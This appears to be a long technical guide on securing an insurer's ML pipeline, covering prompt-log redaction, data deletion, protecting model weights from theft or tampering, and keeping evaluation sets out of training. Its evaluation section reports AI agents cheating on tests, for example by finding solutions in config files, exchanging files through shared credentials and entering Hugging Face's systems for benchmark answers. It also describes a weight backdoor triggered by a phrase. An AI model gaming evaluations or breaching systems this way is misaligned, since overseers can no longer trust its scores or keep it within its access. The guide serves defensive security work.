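Krebs on Security (2024) reported that logs from Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, left out prompts and answers by default. So when thieves used stolen AWS keys to run models there, the victims couldn't tell what the models were being used for. To find out, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key of its own with full logging on. Within minutes, someone was using it for a service that sells sexual chats with AI.

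Tool results are usually the best thing to cut from prompt logs first. The insurer's application could log the claim number instead of the whole record. An engineer who needs the record would look it up in the database, where the rules about medical notes still apply. If the record has changed in the meantime, though, it won't exactly match what the model received.

OpenRouter sends requests to outside providers, and a customer who turns off training excludes those that train on prompts but not those that only store them. To use only zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints, a developer has to set `provider.zdr` to true. This leaves fewer providers to choose from, so it may cost more or rule out a model.

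### Removing identifiers before writing

If the insurer wants to keep the text, its application should remove names, numbers and keys in memory before it writes the entry. A job that cleans the bucket every night leaves each day's entries readable until it runs. If the bucket has versioning turned on, it also keeps the original entry after the job saves the cleaned copy.

The removal works best in this order:

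1. Replace what the application already knows. The customer has logged in, so it has her name, address, phone number and policy number, and can search for exactly those.
2. Replace whatever has a fixed form, such as card numbers, email addresses and most API keys. Red Canary's *AI infrastructure* recommends automatic scans of log files for such keys, and a scan before writing is better still. A password that someone made up has no fixed form, so this step will miss it.
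3. Run a language model or a trained classifier over the rest to find other people's names and addresses, such as the doctor's.
4. Do the same to the answer, the tool results and the error messages, which often repeat the prompt. Drop scanned attachments altogether unless someone really needs them.

Analysts often need to know that two entries came from the same customer, so the application can replace the customer's policy number with a code. An ordinary hash is a poor choice for this code. If policy numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million of them, and a laptop can quickly hash them all to find a match. A keyed hash, like the one that protects a signed link, prevents this as long as the analysts can't get the key.

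No automatic method finds every identifier. Suppose the insurer stores a million entries, 30% of them contain identifiers, those entries have four each on average, and the software misses 2%. The number left is:

1,000,000 × 0.30 × 4 × 0.02 = 24,000

If each of the 300,000 entries has exactly four identifiers and the software misses 2% of identifiers independently, 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of the entries (about 23,300) still contain at least one identifier. If the software instead fails completely on some entries, perhaps because they are in Welsh, only 6,000 entries are affected, but each still has all four identifiers. A second program that also misses 2% would cut the number of missed identifiers from 24,000 to 480 if its misses were unrelated to the first program's. In practice, both will tend to miss the same unusual names.

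The 2% is an assumption, and the insurer has to measure its own rate, since a tool that does well on hospital letters may do badly on hurried chat messages. It could have people mark every identifier in 2,000 random entries, about 2,400 identifiers by the figures above, and then run the software on the same entries. If the software missed 48, the true rate would probably lie between 1.4% and 2.6%, so between 17,000 and 31,000 identifiers would remain in the full log. The range is wider if the misses cluster. Counting each kind of identifier separately would also help, because a low average can hide a high miss rate for passwords.

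Stricter redaction settings miss less personal data but also remove more useful text. Software that removes anything resembling a person's name will also remove the names of drugs and towns, and a model trained on the result may start writing "[NAME]" to customers. Redacted logs still need access limits, because even perfect removal of names leaves descriptions that identify someone, such as "I'm the only vet on the island".

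Personal data is easier to remove from tables than from chats. The insurer can drop the name and phone columns from its claims table before training, with no risk of missing a row. The free-text notes column needs the same treatment as the chats.

### Separating raw from cleaned logs

A few jobs need the original text. An engineer may not be able to reproduce a fault from a cleaned entry, and measuring the miss rate requires comparing cleaned entries with the originals. The insurer could save raw entries only for requests that fail and a random 1% of the rest. If 2% of a million requests fail, it keeps about 30,000 raw entries instead of a million. The raw entries should have their own bucket and encryption key, because the existing bucket-wide grant would cover any prefix in `claims-ml`.

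It can then grant access by purpose:

| Purpose | Entries | People | Kept for |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Fixing faults | Raw, failed requests only | 6 engineers | 14 days |
| Checking the removal of identifiers | Raw, random 1% | 4 reviewers | 14 days |
| Measuring quality | Cleaned | 12 analysts | 180 days |
| Fine-tuning | Cleaned, chosen for training | 5 people who can run the job | One year |
| Labelling | 5,000 cleaned entries that a person has checked | 20 named workers at the vendor | 30 days |

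That makes 47 people if nobody is counted twice, down from 515, and only ten of them can read raw text. The count of ten is right only if the same six engineers control the application's code, since anyone else who can edit the code can in effect read the raw text.

The main drawback is delay. An analyst who finds she needs another field has to ask for it, and a fault that a customer reports after three weeks may be impossible to trace. As with the claims table, the insurer needs to approve exceptions quickly, or people will keep their own copies.

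The vendor's workers could grade answers in a tool the insurer runs, so the files never move to the vendor's storage. The workers could still copy text from the screen, but the insurer would have one less store to clean up.

### Expiry and deletion in derived data

Buckets can automatically delete objects that reach a certain age. Age is normally counted from the object's creation date, and a copy gets a new creation date. If an analyst copies a raw entry on day 13 into another bucket with a 14-day rule, the copy survives until day 27. In a bucket with no rule, it stays indefinitely. Jobs that make copies should carry over the original date and set the expiry from that.

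A customer's request to delete her data raises the same problem, since it has to reach every copy. One way to arrange this is:

1. Give each entry a random ID when the application writes it, and keep the ID in every copy.
2. Let only approved jobs build datasets from the log, and have each job record the IDs it used.
3. When an entry has to go, add its ID to a deletion list. Every job checks the list before it uses an entry.
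4. Delete the entry itself, including old versions and backups, and look up which datasets contain its ID. Rebuild those without it and delete the old ones, along with the copies in `runs/*/data/`.
5. Send the ID to the vendor and ask for written confirmation.
6. Test the procedure with an invented customer. Put a few entries with an unusual phrase in the log, request their deletion, and search every store for the phrase a month later.

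Rebuilding a dataset for each request would be expensive, so the insurer could collect requests and rebuild once a month, if the law allows the delay. Researchers also can no longer repeat an old experiment exactly, because they can keep the scores and the list of IDs but not the text.

Step 5 depends on trusting the vendor. After the Grok Build report, Elon Musk promised that the company would delete everything it had uploaded, but nobody outside the company could verify that it did. The insurer can't verify its vendor's deletions either, which is a good reason to send fewer entries.

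### What deletion cannot undo after training

Deleting an entry from the fine-tuning set doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the weights a little for each batch of examples, and the effects of one entry, such as a customer's letter, are mixed with those of all the others. The model usually won't repeat the letter, but it is more likely to repeat text that appears many times in the training data, which is one reason to remove duplicates before training.

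The reliable remedy is to retrain without the entry, starting from weights that were never trained on it. This is manageable for the insurer because its assistant began as a public model. The insurer can discard the fine-tuned weights and every checkpoint made after the entry was added, then repeat a run that took perhaps a night. A company that used the entry to train a large model from scratch might have to repeat months of work, and is unlikely to do so for one customer.

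A team can reduce the retraining needed after a deletion by splitting its training data in advance into 20 parts, training a separate small model on each and combining their answers. One deletion then means retraining only one of the small models. The separate models usually learn less than a single model trained on everything. The method also saves less retraining when requests arrive together, because 20 deletions spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 parts.

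Methods that need less computation either train the existing model a little further so that it stops producing the text, or filter its answers. It's hard to be sure that the further training has worked, because a tester who tries a thousand prompts without seeing the letter has shown only that those prompts don't produce it. A filter doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the filter.

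Even after retraining, traces of the letter may also remain in weights the insurer has given to a supplier, or in a second model trained on the first model's answers. The best time to decide whether an entry should influence a model is before training starts, when leaving it out takes almost no effort.

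## Protecting model weights and checkpoints

The final weights of run 0412 are ordinary files in `claims-ml`, so anyone with read access can copy them. Someone with a copy needs little more than a suitable computer to run the model.

### What a stolen copy allows

When customers use the claims assistant on the insurer's website, the insurer can filter their questions, limit how many they ask and close their accounts. These controls are in the software around the model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model offline without that software, and the insurer can't monitor, correct or withdraw the copy. The thief can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

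*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists only two things an attacker needs besides the weights. The first is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). By comparison, it cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second is the model's architecture, which an attacker may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND also counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

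Misuse of a hosted model is easier to stop than misuse of copied weights, because cutting off an API key doesn't affect someone who already has the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was available this way for about two weeks without its filters blocking biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

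### Sizes and transfer times

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. A byte is 8 bits, so over a connection of 10 gigabits per second the copy takes

140 × 8 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds.

| File | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
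| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.5 | 35 GB | 28 seconds |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB | 112 seconds |
| Checkpoint: 32-bit weights and two optimiser values | 12 | 840 GB | 11 minutes |
| Adapter with 42 million parameters | 2 | 84 MB | 0.07 seconds |

The checkpoint is six times as large as the 16-bit weights because it stores three 32-bit values for each parameter, which take 12 bytes. These are the weight itself and two running averages that many optimisers use to set the size of the next adjustment. A thief who only wants to run the model can drop the averages and round the weights to fewer bits. RAND advises organisations to plan for 4-bit copies, which still perform decently, and to assume the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the stored file.

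An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to an existing model. One common method leaves each large table of weights unchanged, trains two thin tables, and adds their product to the large one. For a large table of 8,192 by 8,192, two thin tables 16 numbers wide have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters. Adapting two such large tables in each layer of an 80-layer model takes about 42 million parameters.

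If the base model is public, the adapter contains everything the insurer added. An alarm for downloads above 10 GB a day wouldn't go off if someone downloaded a hundred adapters of this size in a day. Even the finished models in `runs/*/model/` average only about 450 MB per object. For small files, the insurer needs an alarm for any read by an unexpected principal.

### What a fine-tuned model reveals about its training data

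Unit 42's *ModeLeak* warns that a stolen adapter could expose sensitive information from fine-tuning. That is plausible, but the researchers copied adapters without trying to recover any training text from them, so they did not measure how much an adapter reveals.

There are two main ways to get at the data. The first is to prompt the model until it repeats something, and a stolen copy allows unlimited attempts. The second is to test whether a particular text was in the training set. Someone with both the fine-tuned weights and the public base model can calculate, for any text *x*,

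*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*, fine-tuned) − log *p*(*x*, base),

where *p* is the probability that each model gives to the text. A large value suggests that fine-tuning included *x* or something similar. Any sentence about insurance will score fairly high because the model has learned the style, so the useful comparison is between sentences that differ only in a name or number. An employer who suspects that a certain employee claimed for a back operation could try the sentence with her name and with a thousand others. The result would be a clue rather than proof. A website that returns only the model's answers makes this much harder, since it doesn't supply the probabilities.

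The insurer can run much the same test on its own model before release:

1. Invent 20 claims, each with a random eight-digit number, and add them to the fine-tuning set. Put ten in once and ten in 20 times.
2. After training, take each invented claim and calculate the probability of its real number and of 999 other random numbers in the same place.
3. Count how often the real number is among the ten most probable. By chance, this should happen for about 0.2 of the 20 claims.

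If eight of the repeated claims are in the top ten and none of the others are, the model is memorising repeated text and the insurer should remove more duplicates. A good result would apply only to that run and that kind of text, and a more effective method might still find memorised text, so the weights should keep the sensitivity label of their training data.

### What a replaced file can do

People who can write to the weights may do more damage than people who can read them. Once someone replaces a file in `runs/0412/model/`, every job and server that later loads the model gets the replacement. If the file is a pickle, as many `.pt` and `.ckpt` files are, any code hidden in it runs with the full permissions of the job's role.

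A `.safetensors` file contains only numbers and a short description of them, so loading one shouldn't run any code. But the numbers themselves may have been altered. An insurer's altered claims assistant, for example, might answer normally until a message contains a certain phrase, and then approve the claim. The insurer would be unlikely to notice this by asking a few test questions.

### ModeLeak: one deployed model could reach the others

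Two flaws in Google's Vertex AI let a single job or model access far more than its own files (The Hacker News, November 2024). Google had fixed both by the time Unit 42 published the details.

The first concerned custom training jobs, which ran under a service agent that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's project and access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A user with only the permission to create custom jobs could therefore reach all of that data.

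The second flaw exposed the models. Google runs customers' deployed models in a tenant project, a separate project that it manages. The account that served a model there had only read access, but it could read the files of every other model the customer had deployed. Unit 42 deployed a malicious model in its own test environment and used that model's account to copy the others, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google's console didn't let users export those language models, but the account could copy the files directly from the bucket.

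Unit 42 advised customers to let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, and to keep test and production environments apart. This is good advice even with the flaws fixed, because a team that deploys a model from a public site is running an untrusted file alongside its own models.

### Predictable bucket names in Vertex AI

No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name. If software generates a bucket name that outsiders can predict, a stranger can create the bucket first. Software that doesn't check who owns the bucket will then save a company's files in the stranger's project.

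A flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, Vertex AI's experiment tracker, allowed an attacker without a login to steal models, replace them with altered ones and run code in another customer's environment. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists it as CVE-2026-2473 in an entry from 20 February 2026. It affected versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026) gives Google's own severity rating of 7.7 out of 10. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency, reproduced by GCVE (2026), records no exploitation.

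Google says customers don't need to do anything, but also that the fix is in version 1.133.0 and later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2500* (2026) lists the affected software as `google-cloud-aiplatform`, a Python package that customers install themselves. A container image built a year ago may well contain an older version, so updating is still worthwhile.

In March 2026, Unit 42 reported a similar flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the same package, both released after that fix, which is a stronger reason to update. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that when a user uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, the package built a bucket name from the project's ID and the region, then checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it. The flaw mattered only if the project didn't already have a bucket with that name.

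In Unit 42's test, researchers replaced the uploaded model within a second and a half, before Google's service read it. The replacement model ran code when the serving program loaded it. No person could have caught the change in that time, but a program that compared the file with a fingerprint made before the upload would have.

Google fixed the Vertex AI SDK flaw by adding a random part to the bucket's name in version 1.144.0 (31 March) and a check of the bucket's owner in version 1.148.0 (15 April). Unit 42 saw no sign that attackers had used the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026).

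The same test raises doubts about how much the 2024 repairs fixed. The code ran under an account with the same name as the one in ModeLeak, `custom-online-prediction`, and it could again read other deployments' files in the tenant project, including a complete model with its weights. Both 2026 fixes concern the upload bucket, and Unit 42 doesn't mention any change to what this account can read. A customer with one especially valuable model should probably give it its own project.

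### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of how well an AI company protects its weights use a scale from a 2024 RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Antivirus software, up-to-date login systems, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, encrypted; a record of every access |
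| SL3 | Criminal groups and the organisation's own staff | No direct read access to weights, even for authorised staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a shared bucket. RAND notes that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. SL3 rules out ordinary read permission because it makes copying trivial. Staff instead use the weights in one of three ways:

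- Through a program that the security team has reviewed, which might accept text and return only the model's answer. Such programs need care. One that returns a single weight on request seems harmless, but a user can run it until all the weights are out.
- On a secured server where up to 100 people can run any code they like, but which limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests a yearly total below 1% of the size of the weights.
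- On an isolated computer, where up to 50 people can work freely but can't bring devices in or take them out.

RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people to make full copies of the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy. It also calls for machines not shared with other organisations and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND gives AWS GovCloud as an example and explicitly excludes standard AWS. A company that keeps its weights in an ordinary S3 bucket therefore can't claim SL3, however good its policies are.

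RAND's example limits are somewhat inconsistent. It suggests that each researcher could take out 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. Together, the 50 accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of a 1 TB model and far above the suggested 1%. The limit that matters is therefore the total for all accounts. If the model uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy is 250 GB. One researcher would need almost 21 years to remove that copy, but 50 working together, or an intruder with all their accounts, would need only five months.

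### What the labs say in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The main purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but that the next models needed a higher standard than the company had at the time.

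An Anthropic risk report from February 2026 has an appendix on how the company secures its model weights. In April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of such reports. Such reviews could make the company's account more reliable, though outsiders still cannot verify most of it.

Evidence about the rest of the industry is thinner. A follow-up report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies the five levels to the methods behind AI systems, which are harder to protect than weights because a short conversation can reveal them. RAND guesses that most leading developers "might already be implementing" measures similar to those in the lower levels.

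RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the top of the scale. A group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, is writing a standard for it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Some of the measures involve rebuilding data centres, so they may take years.

### A procedure for the insurer

An insurer needs to protect the customers whose letters it used to train its claims assistant, and make sure that nobody replaces the model. SL2 with a few measures from SL3 is a reasonable target, since the insurer doesn't need to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing the model.

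1. Put the weights in a separate cloud account with their own bucket and encryption key. A role in the research account then can't reach them through its own broad policy alone. Choose the bucket's name explicitly in every job, and have the job check who owns the bucket before it uploads anything.

2. Create a role for each task. In this design, nobody needs a role that can both read and write everything:

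| Role | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| `weights-train` | The base model and the current run's checkpoints | New files for the current run |
| `weights-release` | Finished models | Signed releases |
| `weights-serve` | Signed releases | Nothing |
| `weights-export` | One approved release | One approved destination |

3. Keep people out of these roles. No notebook, shared workspace or coding agent should run under them, and very few people should be able to start a job with one. Anyone who can open a command line on the serving machine can copy the model from its disk or memory, so turn that off too. A second person should approve every change to the training and serving code.

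4. Require two people other than the requester to approve each release and export. An export approval should name the file, its destination and an expiry date. The insurer should aim to answer on the same day.

5. Restrict what can leave the network. The training and serving machines should be able to reach only the insurer's own buckets and the few services they need. A limit on volume helps with large models. If the assistant sends 20,000 answers a day of 2 KB each, its normal traffic is 40 MB a day. A thief who hid a 35 GB copy in twice that traffic would need more than two years, but an 84 MB adapter would be out in a little over two days.

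6. Sign the files. When training finishes, the job calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. After the two approvals, the release job checks these hashes and signs a list of them, together with the model's name and version. It uses a private key that stays in the key service. An unsigned list in the same bucket would give little protection, since anyone who could replace the model could replace the list as well.

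7. Check the files on loading. The serving program should first download them to its own disk, then verify the signature, the hashes and the expected version, and load exactly those copies. Checking the version stops someone from putting back an old release that has a valid signature but a known fault. At 1 GB per second, hashing 140 GB takes a little over two minutes, or less if the program checks several files at once.

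8. Stop using pickles for new models, and convert the old ones on an isolated machine. Remove the optimiser's values from checkpoints kept only for running the model. For a 32-bit checkpoint, that cuts the size by two thirds. It also means that a thief can't resume training exactly where the insurer stopped.

A signature shows that the release job approved a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the model is safe. If somebody slips altered examples into the fine-tuning set, the job will sign the resulting model like any other, so the insurer still has to control who can change the training data.

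### What strict limits cost

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how few people should have access to weights. Some insisted that a model isn't secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others believed would seriously harm legitimate work without stopping theft.

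The objection is strongest for researchers who study what happens inside a model. They need to see its internal values and often change them, and popular tools for doing so assume full access to the weights. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows wouldn't meet its SL3 rules. If a lab keeps its safety researchers away from the model to protect the weights, it may learn less about whether the model is dangerous.

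The insurer has an easier choice than a leading lab. Its researchers can do most of their experiments on the public base model, with an adapter trained on invented claims. They need the real adapter only when a fault doesn't appear in the substitute, and can then use it on an isolated machine. Working there is slower, but it should affect a few investigations a year rather than everyone's daily work.

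Model weights that are already public don't need to be kept secret, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies because anyone can download another. The insurer's copy still needs protection from tampering, since a thousand jobs may load it. The insurer should let everyone read its base model, allow only one role to replace it, and check each new copy against the publisher's hash. The adapter trained on real claims belongs in the restricted account, even though it is less than a thousandth of the base model's size.

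## Keeping evaluation sets away from training jobs and tested models

The insurer's evaluation team uses 500 questions about claims to decide whether a new version of the claims assistant is ready for customers. If the model has trained on these questions, or can look up the answers during the test, a high score is poor evidence that it will handle new questions well, even if the questions never left the company.

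### How questions and answers reach the model

Suppose the model team needs more fine-tuning examples and writes a job that collects every JSON file in `claims-ml` that contains a question and an answer. The result files in `runs/*/eval/` match, and the job's role can read the whole bucket, so the test ends up in the training data. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that the usual measurements won't reveal the mistake, because the training error falls and the test score rises just as they would if the model had really improved.

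A researcher can make an evaluation set unreliable without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose she tests 20 equally good versions on a set of 500 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If each version would solve 60% of such questions in the long run, chance typically moves its score by about 2.2 points, and the highest of the 20 scores will average about 64%. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the highest score is usually inflated by less than this.

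An AI agent can also find the answers during the test, because it has tools and runs under an access role. If that role can open the answer file, so can the agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents had discovered a solution left in a task's configuration file. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that agents succeeded by finding a solution in at least 0.3% of CAISI's test logs for a set of cybersecurity challenges and at least 0.1% for a set of programming tasks. These rates are low, but the agents had to search the internet for most of what they found, and an agent that can read the insurer's bucket would have an easier search.

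A tested model can also gain an unfair advantage from files left over from earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that its model Claude did this on some tasks by examining the code history from previous trials.

According to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), hiding the questions closes only one of these routes. For example, the insurer's evaluation team wrote its questions from real claims, and the model trains on the table that contains those claims, so it may learn how a claim ended without seeing the question. To prevent this, the team has to remove those claims from the training copy or write questions about claims that arrived after the copy was made.

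### What a leak does to the score

Let *s* be the share of unseen questions that a model gets right, *L* the share of the set that has leaked, and *q* the share of leaked questions that it gets right. Then

score = (1 − *L*) × *s* + *L* × *q*.

Suppose the claims assistant solves 60% of unseen questions and all the leaked ones. If 20% of the questions have leaked, the score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. The insurer would choose this version over one that scores 65% with no leaked questions, and its customers would get worse answers.

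Models don't always get leaked questions right, though. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, invented 2,048 programming tasks, each with an identifier and four possible answers. Nothing in a task indicated the right answer, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained one adapter on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the other half, then compared the two on every task. Across two models and two kinds of task, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from about 25%. If accuracy on the insurer's leaked questions rose by 10.7 points, its score would be 62% instead of 68%.

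The effect of a leaked test on a model's score depends heavily on how many copies are in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data with up to 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 maths problems. Up to ten copies left the score near its starting level, but about 100 raised it to the ceiling. Their models were far smaller than those in commercial use, so the threshold may be different for the insurer. But if every run saves its own copy of the evaluation set to the same bucket, one careless training job could collect hundreds of copies at once.

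Rewording leaked questions may not make them fit for testing again. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the gains from leaked maths problems disappeared when the problems were reworded or given new numbers, but Singh found that gains survived rewording. The difference probably comes from the tasks. The maths models had to recite whole solutions, while Singh's only had to connect an identifier with a short answer, and rewording didn't change that connection.

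Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, is the closest known case to the insurer's careless job. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that the data for its last training stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. The developers had reported the model's score on the same puzzles, and that score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, though the training may also have improved the model's reasoning.

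They also found copies with the same meaning but different wording for 78% of the problems in a set from programming competitions. Filters that compare text miss such copies. When they fine-tuned the model on data with a realistic share of them, its score rose by around 15%.

A leak can also make one model look better than another. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public models by letting each continue writing after it had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions and answers from the same test, reproducing 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered the model's average score over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

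That method shows how much of a score comes from leaked questions, but it underestimates ability, because a model might have solved some of them anyway. It would turn the insurer's 68% into 48%, well below the true 60%. Scoring only the questions that haven't leaked is fairer. The figures in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the remaining GSM8K problems, compared with 91% of the whole set. Even 86% may be too high, since the model may have trained on some of these problems without writing them out.

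### Jobs that write to the same store

Restricting access to the answer file isn't enough if jobs can pass answers to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents under test used a shared credential to exchange files through an internal package store and later entered Hugging Face's systems in search of benchmark solutions. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, before the intrusion.

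Any store that several jobs can both write to and read from can pass data between them, whatever the store is for. If 30 test runs share one, a run that finds an answer can save it in a file that the other 29 can read, and the 30 scores are then no longer independent. If the runs also share a credential, the log can't show which of them wrote the file.

If each job has its own credentials, the access log shows which job made each request, and an administrator can limit a run to its own prefix. Runs can still affect each other through the common store if all their credentials can write to it. Shared packages and datasets should therefore be read-only for every test run, with one separate role to update them.

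The grader, the program that compares a model's work with the correct answers, can also leak those answers. Suppose only the grader can open the answer file, but it saves its detailed results in `runs/0412/eval/`, where the agent in run 0413 can read them. The answers leak even though the permissions on the answer file are correct. A job that can read answers should write only total scores to places that training jobs or tested agents can read.

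### A procedure for the evaluation set

The insurer could divide the work among these roles:

| Role | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| `eval-ask` | Questions | Questions into the workspace of one test run |
| `eval-agent` | Its own workspace and shared packages | Its own workspace |
| `eval-grade` | The agent's finished work and the answers | Detailed results in a restricted bucket; total scores in the tracker |
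| Training roles | Approved datasets | Files for their own run |

1. Put the evaluation set in its own bucket, with questions and answers in separate files that share only a random ID. Old result files, model solutions and grading scripts belong with the answers. Grading scripts can be as revealing as the answers themselves: in tests for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks, although its instructions didn't contain them. Its predecessor did so on one.

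2. Let only the grader read the answers, and start it after the agent has finished. Give each attempt a clean workspace. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing files that reveal the solution and preventing agents from editing anything used in scoring. CAISI runs its own programming tests without internet access. It also advises stating the rules clearly in the prompt, which makes comparisons fairer, but Angulo and colleagues rightly don't count such instructions as a control, since they depend on the tested model's obedience.

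3. Exclude the evaluation bucket from every training role with an explicit deny. Training jobs should read from a list of approved datasets instead of searching a shared bucket. Test runs also need a separate place for their prompt logs, because these contain the questions and often the model's correct answers. If they go to `traces/`, the next fine-tuning job may collect them.

4. Put a marker string in every record, and make each training job search its data for the string before it starts.

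5. Log each read with the role, the run and the files it opened, and have someone review what the agents did. CAISI uses AI models to find suspicious passages and people to check them. The review has to cover every run, since a benchmark that was secure last month may not be secure with today's agent and permissions. A decoy answer file can add an alarm.

6. Retire questions as soon as a training job or tested agent has read their answers, even if nobody can show that the model learned anything. Score the rest of the set in the meantime, and add replacements from a reserve.

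Researchers still need questions they can study, because a total score doesn't explain why a model failed. The insurer could let everyone use 100 practice questions and keep the 500 for release decisions. It can move retired questions into the practice set. Outsiders will find it harder to check a score on secret questions. CAISI suggests publishing the records for a representative part of the test and keeping the rest private.

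Replacing a whole evaluation set is slow. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on that set of 500 programming tasks. Each leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

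*Excess Separability* (2026) advises holding back a random part of the questions when a test is first made, which takes less work than preparing a second set later. If the insurer wrote 1,000 questions and randomly held back 500, a model that had seen neither half should do about equally well on both. Scores of 68% on the used half and 60% on the reserve would differ by about 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence of a leak. A two-point gap could easily arise by chance. Detecting a gap that small as reliably would take roughly 8,000 questions in each half, so the insurer can't use halves of 500 to rule out a small leak.

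### What a marker string can prove

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a random piece of text that a team puts in its evaluation files so that others can find and exclude them. BIG-bench, a collection of language tests from 2022, made the idea well known. Not every important test includes one, and *Excess Separability* notes that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have none.

The string is most useful before training, when an ordinary text search can find it. It doesn't block anything by itself, and *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it works only if the people who train the model know about it and act on it. The insurer can require the search for its own jobs, but not for a supplier's.

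After training, the string can serve as evidence of a leak into the training data. A random string of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model won't guess it. If the insurer has never published the string and the model writes it out, the model must have received it during training or during the test. If the string isn't in the test's prompt or tool results, some file that contained it was in the training data.

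A model that can reproduce a benchmark's canary string may have learned it from a file that contained none of the benchmark's questions. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, but the string also appears in blog posts about AI testing, where a model could have learned it. Even if the questions were in the training data, the string doesn't show how much they raised the score.

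It helps to put a different string in each copy of an evaluation set. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, uses the same string in its public repository and its private questions. A model that reproduces the string may have trained only on the public files, so the maintainers can infer a private leak only if they know the model's developers never had those files. If the insurer gives its evaluation team, its archive and an outside tester separate strings, it can tell which copy leaked from the string that turns up. Searches should also allow for small errors, as *AgentFairBench* does, because a model may change or drop a character.

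A model's failure to produce the string is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the evaluation set. It may have seen the string too few times to memorise it, or a job may have kept the question and answer from each record and dropped the field containing the string. Test runs also create unmarked copies, because the insurer has to remove the string before showing a question to the model. The search before training should therefore also look for the text of the questions. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Google filters its training data by the text of benchmark questions instead of by marker strings. The insurer can easily do both for a set of 500 questions.

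## Writing policy at the level of objects

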